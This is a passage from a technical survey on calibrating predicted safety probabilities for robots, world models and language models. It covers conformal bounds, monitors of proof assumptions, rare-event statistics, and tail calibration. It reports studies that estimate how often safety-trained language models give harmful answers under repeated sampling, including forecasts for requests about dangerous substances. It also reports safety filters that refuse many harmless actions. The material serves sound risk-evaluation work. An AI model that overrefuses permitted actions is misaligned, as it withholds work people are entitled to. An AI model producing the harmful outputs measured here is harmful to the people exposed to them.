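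On 500 distorted racing car forecasts, hand-labelled for the test, adaptation cut the share of unsafe images judged safe from 53% to 7%. The share fell from 22% to 17% for the cart pole and from 18% to 9% for the Donkey Car. Accuracy on ordinary images dropped slightly. Since adaptation makes the evaluator more confident whether or not it is right, an engineer should fit the recalibration map to the adapted evaluator's output.

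### What the conformal bound covers

Mao and colleagues add an error bound to each corrected probability. They divide a separate validation set into equal-sized bins of cases with similar predictions. From each bin they draw N cases at random, with replacement, and record the gap between their average prediction and the share that were safe. They repeat this many times and use conformal prediction to calculate a bound, c. The gap in another such draw has at least a 95% chance of being within c. If the prediction is 92% and c is 4 points, the system reports a range of 88% to 96%.

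The goal was to bound the error for each individual situation, but the theorem covers only the average of a batch. Suppose half the cases in a bin are certain to be safe and the other half have an 84% chance of being safe. The average is 92%, so the bin can easily meet the bound even though the interval from 88% to 96% contains neither true probability.

The batches also come from the validation data, not from new runs. If a bin holds 200 cases and 92% of them were safe, the true frequency is uncertain by about four points either way. But the engineer can choose N, and with N = 10,000 the bound could shrink to half a point, even though redrawing the same 200 cases adds no information about the real system.

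The test on fresh data is therefore better evidence than the theorem. For predictions 18 steps ahead, the bounds contained the observed error 96.2% of the time on the racing car, 96.1% on the cart pole and 98.5% on the Donkey Car. The bounds averaged 9.2, 4.1 and 6.3 percentage points, respectively. Bounds of this size may be precise enough for an early warning, but not for showing that a risk is below 0.1%.

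Safety, as formally defined, also depends only on the state k steps ahead, so a racing car that leaves the track and returns by then counts as safe.

Calibration also depends on the proportion of unsafe cases in the data. In an earlier version of the work, *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2023) resampled both the training and the test data to contain equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases. If only 1% of real cases are unsafe, a risk of 10% that is calibrated on balanced data corresponds to a real risk of about 0.1%. The 2025 paper mentions this resampling only for the training data. This is better because a recalibration map fitted on data with the natural proportions can undo the distortion.

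### A threshold for spills

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates the threshold for acting on the predicted probability and leaves the probability itself uncorrected. In the paper, a robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that is either empty or filled with rice, and it must not spill more than five grains. A latent world model, which forecasts in a compressed code, simulates the next sequence of actions, and a classifier gives a spill probability for each simulated step. The robot goes ahead if the highest of these probabilities is below the threshold ε and stops otherwise.

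A camera image doesn't show whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a filled bottle, a model that used only the camera predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

Kim and colleagues used these 50 spills to set ε. For a permitted miss rate of 12%, conformal prediction puts ε at the sixth lowest of the 50 spill probabilities. By the usual ranking argument, a new spill that is exchangeable with the others then has a 6 in 51 chance, or 11.8%, of falling below ε. The thresholds came out at 0.02 for the camera alone and 0.24 with touch. The guarantee is

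P(robot goes ahead | the action causes a spill) ≤ 0.12

This probability is calculated only over actions that cause a spill. The probability that an action causes a spill, given that the robot went ahead with it, also depends on how many bottles are full and how many harmless pours the robot makes. The first two columns below come from the experiment, with 50 trials for each kind of bottle. The last two are calculated from them.

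| Model | Pours with a full bottle | Pours with an empty bottle | Pours that spill, if half the bottles are full | Pours that spill, if 1 in 100 is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 14% | 18% | 44% | 0.8% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% | 19% | 0.2% |

Both models missed 14% of spills, close to the target. The camera-only robot achieved this by refusing most pours, including 82% of the harmless ones.

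Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) show in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that this kind of bound holds for any score, even a poor one, but that a poor score usually leads to more refusals of safe actions. They measure some of these extra refusals by grouping similar situations and actions into cells. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts none of the recorded hazards must refuse every safe action that shares a cell with a hazard. If 300 of 1,000 safe actions do, it must refuse at least 30% of the safe actions. In a navigation task, they compared three designs. A separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the least overlap between safe actions and hazards, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

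Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most δ requires at least 1/δ − 1 recorded hazards, so 50 spills cannot support a bound below about 2%. The bound also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set of 50 may give a higher miss rate. Refusing an action helps only if the fallback is also safe, and stopping is safe for a pouring robot but often not for a car on a motorway.

The filter itself can also undermine the guarantee. *When World Models Lie* (2026) points out that exchangeability can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Once the filter starts intervening, the robot reaches situations that did not occur in those runs.

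Some systems correct both the probability and the threshold. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) applies temperature scaling to each predicted risk and then sets a conformal threshold for rejecting actions. The scaling doesn't change which actions pass a threshold on the collision risk, but it lets people and other software read the risk as a probability.

### Monitoring the assumptions of a proof

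A calibrated probability can also indicate how likely an existing proof is to apply. A proof about a robot might assume that the robot starts in a certain region and moves according to certain equations. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) build a monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that the assumption holds. They calibrate each monitor with Platt scaling, then combine the outputs into one probability that both assumptions hold.

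They compare five rules for combining the two monitors' outputs, M₁ and M₂. The product M₁M₂ is correct if the assumptions are independent and the monitors are perfectly calibrated. The squared product (M₁M₂)² is a deliberately cautious version of this rule. A weighted average gives more weight to the monitor whose output varies less. Logistic regression and a Bayesian rule learn the combination from data, so they need recordings of both monitors at the same moments.

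Their bounds for the product rest on two kinds of independence. Given the combined output, whether one assumption holds must tell you nothing about the other. And given a monitor's own output, the combined output must tell you nothing more about that monitor's assumption. If the two monitors have maximum calibration errors e₁ and e₂, then when the product equals x (and x is above both errors),

P(both assumptions hold) ≥ (x − e₁)(x − e₂)

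If each monitor has an error of 0.05, a combined output of 90% guarantees a probability of only 72%. Even with perfect monitors, the guarantee would be only 81%, because the proof uses little more than the fact that neither monitor's output can be below the product of the two.

The bound on the product's ECE also requires that knowing the combined output does not increase the variance of either monitor's output. It is

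max[4e₁e₂, √(Var(M₁)·Var(M₂)) + e₁ + e₂ + e₁e₂]

With errors of 0.05 and standard deviations of 0.3, this is 0.19. The corresponding bound for the weighted average is never below 0.5, so it guarantees very little.

Independence is often doubtful, since heavy rain can both blind a sensor and make the road slippery. When a proof needs both assumptions, a common cause of failure does little harm. If each assumption holds with probability 0.9, both hold with probability 0.81 under independence. A common cause can raise this to as much as 0.9, and the lowest possible value is 0.8, when the failures never coincide. But if the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, a common cause is dangerous, because rain that disables both can make a double failure far more likely than if the sensors failed independently.

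The proof guarantees safety whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions are. A bound on the combined monitor's overconfidence about the assumptions therefore also bounds its overconfidence about safety. The monitor may still underestimate the probability of safety, because a system can stay safe after an assumption fails.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated car with too little power to drive straight up a hill and on a simulated underwater vehicle following a pipeline. The table shows how well each rule predicted safety. Overconfidence is the largest amount by which the predicted probability exceeded the observed frequency in any of ten ranges. A negative value means the predicted probability was too low in every range.

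| Rule | ECE, car | Overconfidence, car | ECE, underwater | Overconfidence, underwater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor 1 alone | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Monitor 2 alone | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Product | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Weighted average | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Squared product | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.04 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian rule | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.22 |

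The product did well for a rule that needs no joint data, but its overconfidence of 18 points is still large. Ruchkin and colleagues tried to reduce it by penalizing overconfidence more heavily when calibrating each monitor. This reduced overconfidence for the underwater vehicle, although the vehicle's ECE rose to 0.31. It barely helped for the car, because one monitor became more overconfident at outputs above 90%, where a safety decision would rely on it most.

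### Correcting the number or the model

The main advantage of correcting the predicted safety probability is that the engineer can check it directly against whether runs turn out to be safe. Errors in the one-step forecasts, fog that lasts too long and the evaluator's mistakes all show up in the count of safe and unsafe runs. A verifier, by contrast, can only account for errors that someone has allowed for in the model.

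A corrected probability is much less reusable than a corrected model. In the fog example, a correction fitted for three steps would be far too small for ten. Each new horizon or specification needs its own calibration, and separately corrected probabilities can be inconsistent with each other. A new policy also needs new runs, because it visits different situations. A planner that picks the action with the highest corrected safety probability from many candidates will tend to favour actions whose safety is overestimated.

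The predicted safety probability also doesn't show what to repair. If the model predicts 99% safety and only 95% of runs are safe, the fault could be in the braking forecasts, the fog or the evaluator. Checking individual transitions can locate the error. It also provides far more data, since a run of 1,000 steps yields 1,000 transitions (though not independent ones) but only one final outcome. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) takes this approach for robots controlled through a latent world model. For three tasks, it uses between 80,000 and 200,000 recorded transitions to learn the shape of the model's errors and set conformal bounds on them. Its controller then plans with those bounds.

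The corrected probability seems the better choice for a run-time warning, because the policy and the specification are already fixed. A certificate that must support other specifications needs a corrected model. An engineer can do both by proving a bound with the recalibrated model and checking it against held-out runs. If the proven bound is a 0.1% risk of harm per run and four of 200 runs end in harm, the model is almost certainly wrong somewhere. Seeing no harm in 200 runs is much weaker evidence that the model is right, since this would happen more than a third of the time even if the true risk were 0.5%.

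## Can observed data calibrate the probability of a rare harm?

Observed data can calibrate the probability of a harm only if the harm has happened often enough to estimate how frequent it is. If it has never happened, the data can still put an upper limit on its probability, but anything more precise rests on an assumption. Language models are a partial exception, because an engineer can calculate how likely a model is to write any given text, even text it has never written.

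### Counting trials

Suppose a car completes n independent trials without a collision, and every trial has the same unknown collision probability p. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If no collisions occur in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the probability of a collision at about 3/n. So 10,000 collision-free trials support a limit of 0.0003, and a limit of one in a million requires about 3 million. A single collision in those 3 million trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 in a million.

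The trials have to be independent, but successive moments of one drive are not. If the road stays dry throughout, 10,000 moments of driving provide no evidence about wet roads.

Estimating a risk takes far more data than putting a limit on it. If the true risk is p, the standard error of the frequency observed in n trials is √(p(1 − p)/n), which equals a tenth of p when n is about 100/p. For a risk of 0.001, that means 100,000 trials, with about 100 expected harms. The relative error depends almost entirely on the number of harms. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison, 2012) makes the same point about fitting models. Allison considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem, 200 in 10,000 possibly adequate and 2,000 in 100,000 plenty, although the event rate is 2% each time.

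To reach this accuracy, a recalibration map needs about 100 harms in each range of forecasts it corrects. If the true risk in one range is 0.001 and only 1% of trials fall in that range, the engineer needs 10 million trials.

Some methods give a single estimate of the risk even when no harm has been observed. Laplace's rule of succession estimates it as (harms + 1)/(trials + 2), or about 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 trials without harm. The rule assumes that, before the trials, every risk between 0 and 1 was equally likely. An engineer who was more confident of safety before the trials could get an estimate of 1 in a million from the same data.

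### What recalibration maps do without events

Isotonic regression assigns zero probability to every case scored below the lowest-scored harm in the data, whereas temperature scaling extrapolates a positive probability from common cases. For a yes/no event with a very small predicted probability p, scaling with temperature T gives about p^(1/T), so a temperature of 1.5 turns one in a million into one in ten thousand.

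The result is also very sensitive to T:

| Model's probability | T = 1.4 | T = 1.5 | T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| 1% | 3.6% | 4.5% | 5.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The engineer would need a lot of ordinary data to tell a corrected probability of 17% from one of 20%, but the change in temperature that separates them more than triples the corrected probability of the rare event. Even a perfectly estimated temperature would help only if the model were overconfident about rare events in the same way as about common ones.

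If the model predicted a risk of one in a million in 10,000 calibration cases and none of them ended in harm, the data are compatible with any risk up to three in ten thousand. That range includes both isotonic regression's estimate of zero and temperature scaling's estimate of one in ten thousand, so neither estimate is evidence about the harm.

### Errors that average calibration hides

Suppose a model predicts a collision risk of 0.00001 when the true risk is 0.001. If it makes this error in every case, its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.00099, and its average Brier score rises by less than 0.000001. If it makes the error in one case out of a hundred, the ECE rises by only about 0.00001. A model can therefore have an excellent calibration score and still underestimate the risk of a collision by a factor of 100.

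Counting harms reveals the error much more clearly. Over 10,000 such cases, the model predicts 0.1 harms and about ten occur.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, use a score that depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

r − ln r − 1

This score is zero when the estimate is right. An estimate 100 times too low scores 94, and one 100 times too high scores 3.6. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety work, but an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) proposes a variant that keeps this penalty finite and lets users set how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. Both scores require the true probability, so researchers can use them to compare methods on test problems but not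 to check a forecast of an unknown risk.

### Oversampling harms

When harms are rare, an engineer may collect every recorded harm and only a small sample of harmless cases. A model fitted to this mixture will overstate the risk, but the base rate can correct it. If harms make up a share ȳ of the sample and a share τ of real cases, then

real odds = sample odds × [τ/(1 − τ)] × [(1 − ȳ)/ȳ]

Suppose harms make up half the sample but their real share is 0.001. Correcting for this difference changes the odds for a predicted risk of 90% from 9 to 1 to about 0.009 to 1, which is a risk of 0.9%. Another option is to reweight the cases before fitting. *Rare Events* gives each harm a weight of τ/ȳ = 0.002 and each harmless case a weight of (1 − τ)/(1 − ȳ) = 1.998, where τ is the real share of harms and ȳ is their share of the sample.

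In the best-known work on this, *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), the political scientists King and Zeng warned that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, such as wars, and recommended corrections. *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* reports a later test which found that their correction for small samples somewhat overcorrects with fewer than about 200 cases. Penalised likelihood, which restrains extreme estimates during the fit, seemed unbiased even with very few events.

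Base-rate correction requires the collected harms to be typical of those that really occur, which staged crashes may not be. It also requires knowing τ. If τ is really 0.003, the 0.9% in the example should be 2.6%. Zelig, a statistics package that implements the method, lets the user enter a lower and an upper limit for τ, which reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess. But for a harm that has never happened in ordinary use, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit comes from the rule of three. Oversampling can therefore show which situations are more dangerous than others, but not how dangerous they are overall.

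### Importance sampling

In a simulator, an engineer can make harms more common on purpose and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If p(x) is the original probability of a run x and q(x) is its probability under the altered simulator, then

P(harm) = average over altered runs of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if x ends in harm, otherwise 0)

For example, a collision might require both a brake fault and hard braking ahead. If these are independent and each has a probability of 0.001, the true risk is one in a million. If the engineer raises both probabilities to 0.1, one run in 100 ends in a collision, and each collision gets a weight of (0.001/0.1)² = 0.0001. 10,000 runs then produce about 100 collisions, enough to estimate the risk to within 10%. Ordinary simulation would need 100 million runs for the same precision.

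The method fails if the engineer alters the simulator to make some routes to harm more common but overlooks another. Suppose glare can also cause a collision, with a probability of 0.00001, and the engineer doesn't make glare more common. The true risk is now 11 in a million. About nine times out of ten, 10,000 runs will include no glare collision, and the estimate will be about one in a million. Nothing will look wrong, because the collisions in those runs all have the same weight. The rest of the time, a glare collision will appear with a weight near 1, and the estimate will be roughly ten times too high. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true risk, even though almost every one is far from it.

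For a car, the answer is also only the probability of harm *in the simulator*, however precise the calculation.

### Precursors and pooling

Near misses are more common than collisions, so it is tempting to calculate

P(collision) = P(near miss) × P(collision | near miss)

Suppose a million independent moments of driving include 1,000 near misses and no collisions. The rule of three puts an upper limit of 3/1,000 on the probability of a collision given a near miss. Multiplying this by the observed near-miss rate of 0.001 gives a limit of three in a million. Applying the rule directly to the million collision-free moments gives the same limit, so splitting the calculation into two steps does not lower it.

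It helps only if evidence about the second factor comes from somewhere else. An engineer could stage 10,000 near misses on a test track. If none ended in a collision, the limit would fall to about 0.3 in a million. This assumes that staged near misses are as dangerous as real ones, and that every collision starts with a near miss of the kind counted. A car that fails to detect a stationary lorry might go from normal driving to a collision with no earlier warning. (One can also extrapolate from how close the near misses were, which raises the separate question of whether forecasts get the severity of extreme outcomes right.)

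Pooling across systems increases the number of trials. If 100 cars each complete 30,000 clean trials, the total is 3 million, which supports a limit of one in a million on the fleet's average risk. One faulty car could have a risk of one in 10,000 while the other 99 have none, and the fleet would still have a 5% chance of a clean record. To apply the limit to each car, the engineer has to assume that all the cars are equally safe. A developer who counts trials from before a software update has to make the same assumption about the old and new versions.

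### Rare outputs of language models

Importance sampling is much more useful for a language model. The software draws each token from the model's next-token probabilities, so they determine what it writes rather than forecast it. The engineer therefore knows p(x) exactly for any text, and the estimate applies to the real model, given the prompt and the sampling settings.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed why checking one answer per prompt is a poor test of a model. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without trying to trick them, and had another model judge the answers. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

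| Model | One answer, always taking the likeliest token | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then drew answers from a less safe version of each model and reweighted them. The resulting estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001. They could not check estimates of much smaller probabilities, because their reference values came from 10,000 samples. Even a reference value of 0.001 is based on about ten harmful answers.

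Rewording a request without changing its meaning often changed the probability by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 went from 5 in a trillion to 0.0015. The lower figure is far too small for the researchers to have verified, but this sensitivity to wording is a serious problem for anyone who wants to quote a single probability for "this kind of request".

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested importance sampling on much rarer events. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion runs, so they chose events whose probability can be estimated from fewer. In most of their tests, the event was that a particular token appears somewhere in the text. Even an ordinary run without the token helps estimate how likely it is, because one can add up the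 probabilities the model gave the token at each step.

One method trains a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the method needed about 1,100 samples to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time. Direct sampling needed about 92 million. Training the copy took another 38,400 samples, but even including that training, the method used over 800 times less computation than direct sampling.

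These results are encouraging, but a token is much easier to recognise than a harm. The training also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event, and Yang and colleagues used signals they knew to be informative. They warn that if the altered model misses some routes to the event, the usual check on the spread of the weights may not detect the problem. The glare example fails in the same way.

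Wu and Hilton studied a different kind of randomness, in which the input varies and the model always chooses the most likely token. They used three small transformers and eight artificial input distributions, and estimated how often a model would output a given token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, using 4.3 billion samples. Each estimation method had only about 65,000 model calls, too few for most of the events to appear even once in direct sampling.

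"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. The better extrapolation method splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones. This is only valid if the parts are independent, and being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee that. Importance sampling did best overall, and the recombination method came second.

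That ranking depended on an adjustment. Importance sampling often found no input that produced the token, so it returned zero. Wu and Hilton fitted a curve to each method's estimates that, among other things, raised the zeros to a small positive number. But they fitted it using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu repeated the tests on the same models and input distributions without this adjustment. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, whereas the recombination method tended to overestimate.

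Parulekar and Liu's method is based on multilevel splitting, which makes proper use of precursors. It breaks a rare event into stages, such as six stages with a probability of one in ten each, and restarts the simulation from the cases that reach each stage. This requires a simulation because a real near miss can't be restarted a thousand times. Their method was less biased than recombination, and it did better on two of the three models when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, recombination did better because it mostly overestimated. That makes recombination the safer of the two for a risk assessment, although its estimates are not proven upper limits.

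Reasoning can also provide an estimate when searching for examples is hopeless. Wu and Hilton mention a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function whose output looks random. Nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. The estimate would rest on an argument about how the model works, without any observed events.

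### Forecasting behaviour at deployment scale

A developer might test a model on 1,000 queries and then release it to users who send millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the risk at the larger scale from the most dangerous queries in the test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then extrapolate as follows:

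1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score ψ = −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten highest scores among the test queries.
3. Fit a straight line between these scores and the logarithm of how rare such queries are.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Suppose the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is therefore 0.002 for the one-in-10,000 query and 0.017 for the one-in-100,000 query, which is far above the probability for any query in the test.

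The main experiment used automatically written requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time.

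These forecasts are good enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear, but not to support a guarantee, because more than a quarter of them were wrong by more than a factor of ten. The extrapolation also assumes that the trend stays linear and that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour.

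Most of their results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same harm. Angell and colleagues addressed this by estimating the probability of any answer their judge labeled harmful. They estimated it for 30% of a set of reworded requests and used the results to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, with good agreement.

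### Calibrating harm classifiers

Counting most harms requires judging whether each answer is harmful. At scale, another model usually makes this judgment, and its probabilities may need recalibration too. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined language models trained to flag harmful prompts and answers. Several widely used ones, including three versions of Llama-Guard, were overconfident, but others, such as Aegis-Guard, were not.

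No single correction worked for all the classifiers. On a set of adversarial prompts, Llama-Guard had an expected calibration error of 69.3%. Temperature scaling reduced this to 65.6%, and contextual calibration, which measures the classifier's bias on an input without content and removes it, reduced it to 58.7%. But for one version of Aegis-Guard, contextual calibration raised the error from 40.4% to 54.5%. Temperature scaling tended to help more when the classifiers were classifying answers.

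A classifier calibrated on a benchmark also needs the base-rate correction. If half the benchmark answers are harmful but only one in 10,000 answers in real use is, a calibrated 90% probability of harm on the benchmark corresponds to about 0.09% in real use.

Using a classifier to count rare harms is harder still. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, it will flag 0.109% of all answers, and about 11 in 12 of those flags will be false. An engineer can subtract the expected false alarms, but only if their rate is known very precisely. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.001 to within 10% takes about 100,000 harmless answers with reliable labels. Even then, a 10% error in that rate could move the estimated rate of harm to about zero or about two in 10,000.

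## Do forecasts calibrated overall stay calibrated for extreme outcomes?

A forecast can pass the standard calibration check and still be badly wrong about extreme outcomes, because extremes make up too few of the cases to affect the result. If harm means that a measured quantity exceeds a high threshold, an engineer also has to check how often outcomes exceed it and by how much.

For a car, the forecast quantity might be the deceleration it needs to avoid a collision. Tyres on a dry road can supply about 8 m/s². If the car needs more, it will hit something, and the impact gets harder as the required deceleration rises. Suppose this happens in 1% of cases. However wrong the forecasts are about decelerations above 8 m/s², the error affects only 1% of the probability integral transform (PIT) values, so the histogram will still look almost flat.

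### Occurrence and severity

Allen and colleagues define tail calibration by two conditions on outcomes Y above a high threshold t. The occurrence condition is that outcomes pass the threshold as often as the forecasts say on average:

P(Y > t) / E[1 − F(t)] → 1

The severity condition concerns the outcomes that do pass it. For each one, the engineer calculates an excess PIT value,

Z = [F(Y) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

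which is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. If F(8) = 0.98, F(9) = 0.995 and the car turns out to need 9 m/s², then Z = 0.015/0.02 = 0.75. These values should be uniform:

P(Z ≤ u | Y > t) → u

The arrows mean that both conditions must hold in the limit as t approaches the largest possible outcome. In practice, engineers check them at a few high thresholds.

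Either condition can hold without the other. If a model gives every deceleration above 8 a tenth of its true probability, it forecasts severity correctly, but harm happens ten times as often as forecast. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed forecaster" who gets the frequency right and the severity wrong. Each outcome follows an exponential distribution with its own rate, and the forecaster issues an exponential distribution whose rate is drawn independently from the same distribution of rates. If the rates follow a gamma distribution with mean 1 and variance ¼, outcomes exceed 12 in 0.39% of cases, which matches the average forecast probability. But outcomes above 12 exceed it by 5.3 on average, whereas the forecasts imply 1.3. Large outcomes mostly come from cases with a low rate, which the forecaster can't identify.

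Auto-calibration implies tail calibration, but uniform PIT values do not. Suppose the outcome is uniform between 0 and 1, and the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between two forecasts, a uniform distribution from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The outcome always falls in the upper half of the first forecast and the lower half of the second, so the pooled PIT values are exactly uniform. But the true chance of an outcome above 0.99 is 1%, while the forecast probabilities are 0.5% and 50.5%, which average about 25 times the true value.

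Real forecasts that are calibrated overall can still underestimate extremes, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. Allen and colleagues examined 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. They corrected the forecasts with ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) in two versions, one using a logistic distribution and the other a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier upper tail. Both versions were well calibrated overall, and the logistic one had a continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) about 1% better. But the logistic version's upper tail was much too light, so it underestimated heavy rain.

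The other version did far better in the tail, but it clearly failed a test of severity at 5 mm (p below 0.01). Its result was doubtful at 10 mm (p = 0.01), and it passed at 15 mm (p = 0.83). Only about one observation in 200 exceeded 15 mm, so the last test had much less data to detect a fault.

Tail calibration is also averaged over cases, so a model that always forecasts the long-run distribution meets both conditions. Allen and colleagues suggest grouping the cases by relevant circumstances and checking each group, which leaves even fewer extreme outcomes in each check.

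### Beyond the largest observation

Quantile recalibration corrects the tail only as far as the calibration set reaches. Let p_max be the largest of its n PIT values. If the engineer uses the plain observed frequencies, the map sends p_max to 1, and every outcome beyond that point becomes impossible. A simple remedy is to send p_max to n/(n + 1) instead and draw a straight line from there to 1. For p above p_max, this gives

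1 − R(p) = k(1 − p), where k = 1 / [(n + 1)(1 − p_max)]

so the corrected chance of exceeding a value y in this range is

k × [1 − F(y)]

The corrected tail is the original model's tail multiplied by a constant. The constant cancels in the excess distribution, so recalibration does not change the predicted severity, which has not been tested against any observations.

Even the constant depends on a single outcome, the largest of the n observed. The true chance that a new outcome exceeds it averages 1/(n + 1), but one time in twenty that chance is above about 3/n, as in the rule of three, and one time in twenty it is below about 0.05/n.

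Suppose a model issues normal forecasts with a standard deviation of 1 when the true standard deviation is 2. The engineer has 999 calibration cases, and the table assumes their PIT values fall at typical positions. The largest outcome among them is then about 6.2 above the forecast mean.

| Distance above the forecast mean | True chance of exceeding it | Original model | After quantile recalibration |
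|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 1 in a billion | 0.12% |
| 8 | 1 in 32,000 | less than 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 500 million |

Recalibration works almost perfectly within the range of the calibration data, but just beyond that range the recalibrated probability is about 16,000 times too low. Doubling every standard deviation would get all three rows right, but only because the true distribution here is normal. The two corrections give nearly the same results wherever there are observations, so the calibration set provides no basis for choosing between them.

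### Correcting the tail during fitting

Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, tried to improve calibration in the tail by changing the training objective. They corrected the UK Met Office's 72-hour ensemble forecasts of wind speed at 124 stations, fitting the corrections on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing them on the following 15 months. They defined extreme winds as those above 12.5 m/s, which made up about 2.5% of the training observations.

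Standard EMOS, with a normal distribution cut off at zero, looked calibrated overall, but its tail was too light. Instead of minimising the CRPS alone, Wessel and colleagues then minimised

average CRPS + γ × (tail miscalibration)

where tail miscalibration combines the errors in occurrence and severity, and γ sets the weight of the penalty. They also tried adding a threshold-weighted CRPS, which counts only the part of the forecast above 12.5 m/s, in place of the penalty.

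They repeated this with two kinds of neural network. A distributional regression network predicts the centre and width of the same truncated normal distribution, and a conditional generative model produces samples without assuming a shape for the distribution. The table shows how the errors changed at γ = 5, where negative figures are improvements.

| Model | Added to the CRPS | CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
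|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMOS | Tail penalty | +4.8% | +187% | −65% |
| EMOS | Weighted CRPS | +0.1% | +14% | −45% |
| Regression network | Tail penalty | +0.1% | +16% | −2% |
| Regression network | Weighted CRPS | +0.1% | −10% | −49% |
| Generative model | Tail penalty | +1.0% | +42% | −57% |
| Generative model | Weighted CRPS | +0.2% | −1% | −49% |

The 187% figure is so large because EMOS had very little overall miscalibration to begin with. In absolute terms, calibration improved more in the tail than it deteriorated elsewhere.

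The trade-off arises because the truncated normal distribution has only two adjustable parameters, its centre and width. To put more probability on extreme winds, the fit has to shift or widen the whole forecast, which makes it too wide for ordinary winds. If the model could represent the true distribution exactly, there would be no trade-off, because the true distribution has the best expected CRPS and is calibrated both overall and in the tail. A flexible shape was not enough to calibrate the tail, though, since the generative model has no fixed shape and its tail was still miscalibrated.

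For the two networks, the weighted CRPS roughly halved the tail error with almost no drawback. That makes it more attractive here, although the same γ does not give both additions the same strength. Penalizing *overall* miscalibration had less predictable effects, increasing the regression network's tail miscalibration by 59% but reducing the generative model's by 33%.

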